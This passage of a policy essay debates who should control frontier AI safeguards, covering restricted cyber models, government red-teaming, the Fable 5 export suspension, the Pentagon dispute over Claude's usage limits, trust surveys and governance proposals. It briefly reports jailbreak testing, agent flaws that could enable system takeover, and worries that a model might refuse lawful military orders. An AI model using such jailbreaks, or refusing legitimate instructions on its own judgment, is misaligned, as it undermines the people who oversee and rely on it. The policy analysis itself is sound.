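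OpenAI did something similar in September with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. The version on general sale refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said it would give only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities. It plans to use a programme called Daybreak to widen access and offer less restrictive cyber safeguards.

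This approach restricts ordinary customers less than withholding the whole model would. A novelist or an accountant can use Astra without noticing the limits. But a hospital's security team may need the abilities that OpenAI withholds, because people must find flaws before they can either repair or exploit them. The team must then persuade OpenAI that it can be trusted.

### What government testers may see

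Government testing institutes can examine some of these models before release. In August 2024, the American institute now called CAISI signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. UK AISI also tests models with the developers' consent.

Testers can get much more access than customers do. In 2025 OpenAI gave UK AISI versions of its models with some safeguards removed, unreleased versions of the safeguards, and the reasoning of systems that monitored for misuse. Testers can use this access to learn how hard the safeguards are to get past and, with them removed, what a model could do for an attacker who succeeded.

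During these tests in 2025, CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined the flaws with another technique to take control of the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

The agreements do not let either institute block a release. If a developer disliked the results, it could release the model anyway or stop cooperating, unless a law prevented it. EU law now limits this freedom to some extent, because the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market.

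### Who stopped Claude Fable 5?

The US government also stopped a model, Anthropic's Fable 5, in 2026, but by directive rather than through its testers. Before Fable 5 went on sale, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past its safeguards. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that none of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards across a wide range of requests.

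On 12 June, days after the launch, Anthropic received a private letter from the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent department. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreigners in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* explains that Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could not reliably check its users' nationality. The government therefore caused the suspension without ordering a complete shutdown.

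Commerce acted after Amazon and other companies warned that people could jailbreak and misuse the models, according to *US Govt Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Mythos 5, Fable 5*. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and a launch partner for Mythos Preview, so officials had some reason to take the warning seriously.

Anthropic thought the order was a misunderstanding. According to Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*, the company described the technique as asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said the flaws it had been shown were minor and already known, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same work. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". The letter gave no details of the danger, so outsiders could not judge whether Anthropic was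 playing it down.

The legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce used an "is informed" notice, which lets it privately tell a single company that it needs an export licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence use by people from certain countries, including Russia and China. The order covered foreigners from every country, and Commerce did not say what military-intelligence use it had in mind.

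It is also unclear whether using a model counts as an export. A user gets answers but never receives the model's weights or code, and Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could reply that a foreign company might use the answers to train a copy, a practice known as distillation. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes recover a finished program's source code, but the rules do not treat giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

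A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June, and Commerce lifted it a week later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the company had promised to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on protocols for future models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 on 1 July. It restored Mythos 5 only for vetted organisations in the United States, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

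The suspension may have been justified on safety grounds, but nobody could have predicted it from published rules. *Echoes of Export Control Past* (Forecast International, 2026) quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim's objection that it was "not based on any formal testing process or agreed-upon thresholds". Another developer could not tell from the order what it had to fix before selling a similar model.

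OpenAI was affected within two weeks. Ghaffary and Eastland report that Sam Altman agreed, at the government's request, to offer GPT-5.6 Sol first to partners the administration had approved.

| Model, all 2026 | What the public could use at first | Who could use more | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Nothing | Launch partners and other selected organisations | Anthropic |
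| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Fable 5, with some requests sent to another model | Selected users of Mythos 5 | Anthropic, but Commerce imposed a licence requirement in June |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Nothing during the preview | Selected partners | OpenAI, with the administration's approval |
| GPT-6 Astra | A version that refuses advanced cyber requests | A small group of testers, with wider access planned through Daybreak | OpenAI |

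### When the government wants fewer limits

The Trump administration has also fought a developer for being too restrictive. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its limits but refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

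The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts both sides accept. Anthropic's rules for the department already permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The two remaining limits were only contract terms. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not directly see how the department used the model.

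On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would cut it off and label it a supply chain risk, which would treat Claude as a danger to national security. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which would treat Claude as essential, to force Anthropic to supply it without the limits.

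At 3:47 p.m. that day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, and in early March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws.

The government's best argument is about democratic control. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, argues that decisions about war must remain with officials who answer to the president and the public. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a vendor able to withhold or alter important technology creates a military risk even if it does not intend sabotage. A commander could discover in the middle of an operation that a model will refuse a lawful order.

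Anthropic accepted that the department makes military decisions, but argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose whom to kill and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address. It also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The reliability argument is easier to defend, because a manufacturer knows things about its product's faults that a buyer may not. The surveillance argument is closer to a political judgement, and Congress can change the law if it thinks the law is out of date. Still, Anthropic was refusing to supply one tool to a customer that said it had many other vendors, not stopping the government from carrying out surveillance. But if every capable developer imposed the same limits, those limits would in effect be a rule that nobody had voted for.

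### Two courts, two answers

The department could have ended its contracts and bought another model, as the California judge said. The lawsuits concern the much broader penalties. Anthropic had to bring two cases because challenges under the two laws go to different courts.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A military procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
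| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system |
| Did Anthropic qualify? | No | Yes, by a vote of 2 to 1 |
| Was the government punishing Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, it was responding to a contract dispute |
| Did Anthropic have a right to respond before the penalty? | Yes | No, a later opportunity was enough |

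The courts disagreed partly because the laws are worded differently. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that in the D.C. case, Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, whatever the company's motive. But the courts also drew opposite conclusions about the government's motive. The California judge relied on signs that officials did not really see Anthropic as a saboteur. For example, they pursued a contract with it right after the ban and later discussed working together on Mythos. The D.C. majority found that the refused contract term, rather than Anthropic's public advocacy, had caused the ban, because the department had kept trying to do business with the company during years of that advocacy.

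The D.C. ruling could discourage safety work well beyond this dispute. Developers routinely train models to refuse some requests, and under the majority's reading, the government might treat any such refusal as a supply chain risk if it interfered with a federal system. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that officials could use the law against any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions they disliked. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their employers' competitor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

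On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. The California judge has permanently barred the government from enforcing one designation, but the other remains in force, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* advises contractors to keep treating it as binding.

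### Is there a gap in democratic control?

Just Security's essay on Mythos argues that these decisions should not depend on a company's goodwill. When Anthropic held the model back in April, the essay says, no regulator could have required it to, and no government could have stopped a general release. The next developer with such a model might sell it to anyone, or publish its weights, after which nobody could withdraw it. The essay proposes a law that would let a regulator test a model before release and pause it if it exceeded a limit set in advance.

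The essay's claim that no government could have stopped a release now looks too strong, because about two months later the US Commerce Department took a model off the market with a letter. It is uncertain whether export-control law gave officials this power. They also had no published test for when to use it, so the essay's case for a law still holds.

Defenders of Anthropic's choice can reply that waiting for such a law was too risky. Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary, because software makers needed time to prepare before other models gained the same abilities. By late June, OpenAI had a model that the administration also wanted to restrict, which supports his view of the timing. Congress still had not passed a law on frontier models by early December. If Anthropic had kept Mythos from everyone until Congress acted, its partners could not have used the model to repair the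 flaws it had found.

Urgency justified Anthropic's first list, but it is a weaker reason for leaving later lists to the company. Public bodies can allocate scarce protection quickly if they prepare. On 1 December 2020, ten days before the Food and Drug Administration authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine, a federal advisory committee voted in public that health workers and residents of care homes should get the first doses. The committee could decide in advance because it knew that vaccines were coming. Officials would need similar notice of a new model, which they get under the government's voluntary review framework only if the developer agrees.

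A law could let a developer give a first group of defenders access to a model in an emergency, then require a public agency to confirm or change the list within, say, 60 days. The developer would still explain what the model could do and who could use it safely. The agency would publish its criteria and hear appeals from those left out.

Putting an American agency in charge of the list would bring back the risk of political favouritism. Foreigners would also have little influence, since the agency would answer to American voters. A hospital in Germany runs much of the same software as one in Ohio, but it could not have joined the vetted American organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 in July.

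## Do effective safeguards earn trust and the right to decide?

Anthropic may have picked the right organisations to receive Claude Mythos Preview, and even a bank it left out might agree that the list was sensible. That would not show that a company should decide which of the world's banks can repair their systems first.

Whether a safeguard works, whether people trust the company that runs it, and whether the company has the right to decide for them are separate questions. A surgeon can be highly skilled and have her patient's complete trust, but she has no right to operate if he refuses.

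The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine worked, and Britain's health service had the authority to recommend it. After a fraudulent 1998 paper linked the vaccine to autism, many parents stopped trusting it, and coverage among English two-year-olds fell from about 92% to 80%.

Certification failed as a safeguard for the Boeing 737 MAX. The US Federal Aviation Administration had legal authority to certify the aircraft, and airlines and foreign regulators trusted its certificate. But the agency had left much of the checking to Boeing employees and did not understand the danger of a new flight-control system. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

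### Whom people trust with AI

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, conducted in 2024 and published in April 2025. In the survey, 59% of the public and 55% of the experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Similar shares, 62% of the public and 53% of the experts, had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively.

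In a 2025 Gallup survey of 3,128 US adults, 80% said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. In a British survey of 3,513 people by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 88% thought it important for government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. Many people therefore seem to think that government has the right to decide about AI, even if they doubt that it will decide well.

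Trust in government also varies widely between countries. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 55% of people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, but the figure was 89% in India, 44% in the United States and 22% in Greece. A developer that applies one set of rules worldwide will face some people who would much rather have their government decide and others who trust neither the government nor the developer.

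All these surveys predate the break-ins of 2026. Pew asked Americans about companies in general, so its results cannot show whether people trust Anthropic more than Meta. People may also act differently from what they tell pollsters. For example, someone who distrusts AI companies may still paste a chatbot's answer into a report without reading it.

### What happens when users stop checking

*Trust or Check?* models repeated dealings between a user and a developer. The developer chooses whether to pay for safety, and the user chooses whether to use the product and how often to check it. The paper treats less checking as more trust.

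The numbers in this example are invented, but the gains follow the paper's formulas. A developer earns 10 each time someone uses its model, safety costs it 3, and a user can come back for up to ten rounds.

| Developer's average gain per round | Safe model | Unsafe model, fine of 1 | Unsafe model, fine of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users never check | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| Users check every time and leave if they find a problem | 7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
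| Nobody uses the model | −3 | 0 | 0 |

If users check every time, even a small fine is enough to keep developers safe, because an unsafe developer loses its customers after one round. But checking takes effort. Suppose a safe model is worth 10 to a user and each check reduces that by 2. As long as every developer behaves well, a user who never checks gets 10 and one who always checks gets 8, so users learn to stop checking. With a fine of 1, developers can then earn more by neglecting safety.

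A fine of 5 removes that temptation because it exceeds the cost of safety. But as the bottom row shows, the fine has no effect if people refuse to use the product, because a developer without customers has no reason to pay for safety. Complete distrust can therefore leave everyone stuck with unsafe products that nobody uses.

The paper finds three stable outcomes: unsafe AI that nobody uses, unsafe AI that most people use, and safe AI that most people use. The safe outcome requires a penalty larger than the cost of safety, and checks easy enough that users keep making some. Users don't need to check every time. Over ten rounds, a user who checks the first three and then one in ten of the rest makes 3.7 checks on average. In a version of the model where users and developers learn from their own experience, the safe outcome is more robust when users follow a mixture of strategies.

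The model leaves out two problems that matter for frontier AI. It assumes that a check reveals whether the developer behaved safely, but a hospital can only check whether an AI system summarises patient records correctly, not whether it would help a stranger make a virus more contagious. The model also gives people who never use a product a payoff of zero, whatever the developer does, even though they could fall ill in an epidemic like everyone else. For dangers like these, someone with access to the developer's systems has to check them on the public's behalf.

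### The case for a certificate

*Trust or Check?* treats looking up a regulator's audit as a form of checking, so one public audit could make checking easier for every user. Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose independent certification for a similar reason. They argue that buyers cannot tell a company that does careful safety work from one that only advertises it. Buyers therefore discount both companies' claims, and the careful company earns nothing extra for its work.

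Investors have the same difficulty. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 people working in venture capital. In it, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

Publishing more would expose the careful company to lawsuits and inform its competitors, while a rival that said little would avoid both. If an independent body had checked the careful company's claims, a certificate could reward the company without making it publish every detail.

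The proposed certificate would cover what happens after people start using a system, as well as test scores and internal procedures. For example, a company selling a diagnostic model to hospitals would need to show benefits as well as the absence of harm, perhaps by showing that patients got the right treatment sooner.

This approach works better for a hospital product than for the worst dangers of frontier models. If nobody has yet used a model to start an epidemic, that is little evidence that its filters would stop someone who tried. An assessor would have to fall back on tests, despite their weaknesses.

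A certificate can also mislead people if the certifier is careless. TRUSTe, an American company, sold privacy seals for websites to display. The economist Benjamin Edelman found in 2011 that sites with its seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from a seal that was easy to get. In 2014 TRUSTe settled Federal Trade Commission charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised.

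Even a strict certificate would not settle who should decide what a safeguard blocks. An assessor could confirm that a filter stops 99% of the requests a developer wants to block, but this would not show that the developer should decide which biological research to block.

### What law can and cannot do

Abiri argues that law cannot manufacture trust, but it can "structure recognition". By this he means that law can give people reasons to accept a decision as rightful, such as a known author, an explanation they can follow and a way to challenge it. He proposes three principles, which the case of the biologist with the blocked virus request can illustrate:

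- **Integration:** A body that people already treat as authoritative writes or adopts the rules. A legislature or health agency would decide which virus research needs permission, instead of the developer's staff.
- **Familiarity:** People get the rules and reasons in a form they know. The biologist would receive a short letter in plain language telling her which rule she had broken, and could look up when that rule last changed.
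- **Contestation:** Someone impartial can review the decision. If the reviewer found that the rule itself was bad, the remedy would change the rule as well as reopen her account.

Abiri's main evidence comes from social media. The platforms gave far more people a way to publish and organise, yet the public increasingly questioned why a few companies should set the rules for speech. Good performance did not prevent that conflict, and he expects the same with AI. He also cites the psychologist Tom Tyler, whose research found that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when the authority treats them fairly and explains its decisions.

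Privacy scandals and political polarisation also damaged the reputation of social media, so a lack of public authorship can explain only part of the backlash. Defining legitimacy by what people believe is also a problem, because a company might be seen as legitimate for an impressive procedure that changes nothing important. People deciding whether they should accept its authority have to ask who can overrule it.

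### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has gone furthest in letting outsiders overrule a technology company. Meta, then called Facebook, funded the Board through a $130 million trust. The company chose the first four co-chairs, including a former prime minister of Denmark. They helped it select the other members, who included a former European human rights judge and several journalists. Users can appeal to the Board but have no say in who sits on it.

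Meta must follow the Oversight Board's decision on an individual post unless doing so would break the law. It must respond to the Board's broader policy recommendations but can reject them.

The Oversight Board reported that users sent it more than a million appeals in its first full year. It published 20 decisions and overturned Meta in 14 of them. The Board picks cases that raise wider questions, so almost everyone who appeals gets no ruling. In December 2025 it reported that Meta had consistently followed its decisions on posts and had carried out about three quarters of its more than 300 recommendations.

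That is a good record for a body with no legal power. But the figure gives equal weight to a clearer notice to users and a major policy change, and the Board did not control Meta's biggest decisions. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful conduct. The Board later criticised the company for announcing the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", but could not reverse them.

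A similar board for AI could reopen the biologist's account, which would help her. But she would still depend on the developer to keep the board running and to write the rules it applied.

### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains Claude partly on a written set of principles called a constitution. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, let members of the public draft an alternative. About 1,000 American adults proposed principles and voted on one another's suggestions through Polis, an online tool for finding agreement between groups with different opinions. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

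The public's constitution and Anthropic's overlapped by about half. The public's put more weight on objectivity and making models accessible to disabled people. Anthropic then trained one small model on each constitution. The two performed about equally well on language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias across nine social categories. This is some evidence that public drafting need not make a model worse.

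Nobody outside the United States took part, although people use Claude in many countries. Anthropic and its partner also decided whom to recruit, which similar statements to merge, and how to turn the results into training material, and Anthropic did not have to use the public's version.

Anthropic used very little of what the experiment produced. In 2024 it added a principle on disability rights from the experiment to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution, which its own staff had written with comments from outside experts.

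OpenAI ran a comparable exercise in 2025. It asked about 1,000 people in several countries how models should behave, and compared their answers with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should act. It adopted some of the changes this suggested and rejected others. In both exercises, the company made the final decision after taking advice from the public.

### The Paris call

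The Paris call of 9 November 2026 brought governments into the process. Its text, reproduced in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of frontier AI alone.

Press accounts disagree about who signed. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) gives the list from the Canadian prime minister's office:

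- **Governments:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.
- **Civil society:** AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero and SaferAI.

Global News also counts Japan among the endorsers. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) names Japan only as a participant in the meeting, along with Britain, Sierra Leone and the US Treasury secretary. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister stressed afterwards that states could take different approaches to supervising models, so Japan probably attended without signing. China did not sign, according to BetaKit.

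The four civil society signatories are research and policy organisations, including LawZero, a laboratory founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They bring expertise, but none represents workers, consumers or people harmed by AI systems.

Some of the promises would make developers easier to check. ABC Color reports that the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of model evaluations in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. If they do, a German hospital could compare models from several developers without asking each one for its results. Governments promised to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

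But the Paris Call is not binding, and Libnanews found neither a timetable nor penalties in the French presidency's announcement. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the call lacks means of enforcement. A signatory that closed its models to independent testers would break its word, but no body set up by the call could make it reopen them.

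### The Dumfries House principles

One of the principles that King Charles launched on 4 December 2026 is that "technical power confers no right to govern", according to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026). Another would leave to humans any decision to kill or convict people, or to deny them care or liberty.

Companies helped to write these limits on their own authority. The process began with a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland in September and continued in confidential discussions, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). The foundation, a charity that brings together American and European leaders, ran those discussions. The National reports that Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon sent people to the launch. Meta is not on that list. The public had no opportunity to comment on a draft.

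According to Freedom Bunker, none of the companies has formally signed the principles, although royal sources described their help with the drafting and their attendance as voluntary support. The launch statement reproduced in IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) presents the principles as values and limits that people might use to judge their choices. A developer that ignored the principles would risk embarrassment at most.

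The king's involvement also shows that prestige is different from a mandate to make rules. An Associated Press story on WSOC-TV describes his ability to bring people together away from party politics, which may have persuaded rivals to meet. But voters did not choose him, and in Britain elected politicians make the law. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants leaders of the G20, a group of major economies, to ratify a global AI agreement in Manchester in November 2027. If they do, governments could adopt the principles and give them an authority that the king cannot.

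### Recourse and representation

Unions, religious organisations and campaign groups are asking for more say in these decisions. Endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI, include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the campaign group Pause AI. They disagree about much else, so their common demand is hard to attribute to one political camp.

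The case for representation is that people who bear a risk should have a say before someone else accepts it for them. Nobody in Tumbler Ridge had a say in when OpenAI would warn the police about a user. The case for recourse is that even a good rule will sometimes produce a bad decision. The father in San Francisco whose medical photographs Google mistook for abuse had no way to get his account back, even after the police cleared him.

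Developers can reply that wide consultation is too slow for a field in which models change every few months. Consultation can also give participants little real influence. In 2012 Facebook users voted on whether to give up their right to vote on the site's policies. About 88% of the 670,000 who took part wanted to keep it. But Facebook had promised to respect the result only if 30% of its users, some 300 million people, voted, and it abolished the votes.

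Public agencies can run bad consultations too. When the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on internet regulation in 2017, it received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 8.5 million from a campaign that broadband companies paid for.

A smaller, more carefully chosen group can avoid some of these problems. In 2016 Ireland recruited 99 citizens to reflect the country's population and asked them to consider its constitutional ban on abortion, among other subjects. They heard from experts and campaigners over five weekends and recommended ending the ban. Parliament put the question to a referendum in May 2018, and 66% of voters agreed. The group had influence because parliament took up its advice and voters made the final decision.

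The Irish process took about 18 months, which would be far too long for deciding how to contain an escaped agent but reasonable for a question that changes more slowly, such as how much privacy users should give up so that developers can detect planned attacks. An agency could apply a rule with an expiry date in the meantime.

Recourse can work faster because it deals with one decision at a time. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users of social networks and online marketplaces can take a dispute over a removed post or suspended account to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The platform normally pays the fees but does not have to accept the result. A law for frontier developers could use the same kind of body and make its decisions binding, with an exception for urgent dangers. The biologist whose account was closed could then show her government licence to an independent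 body.
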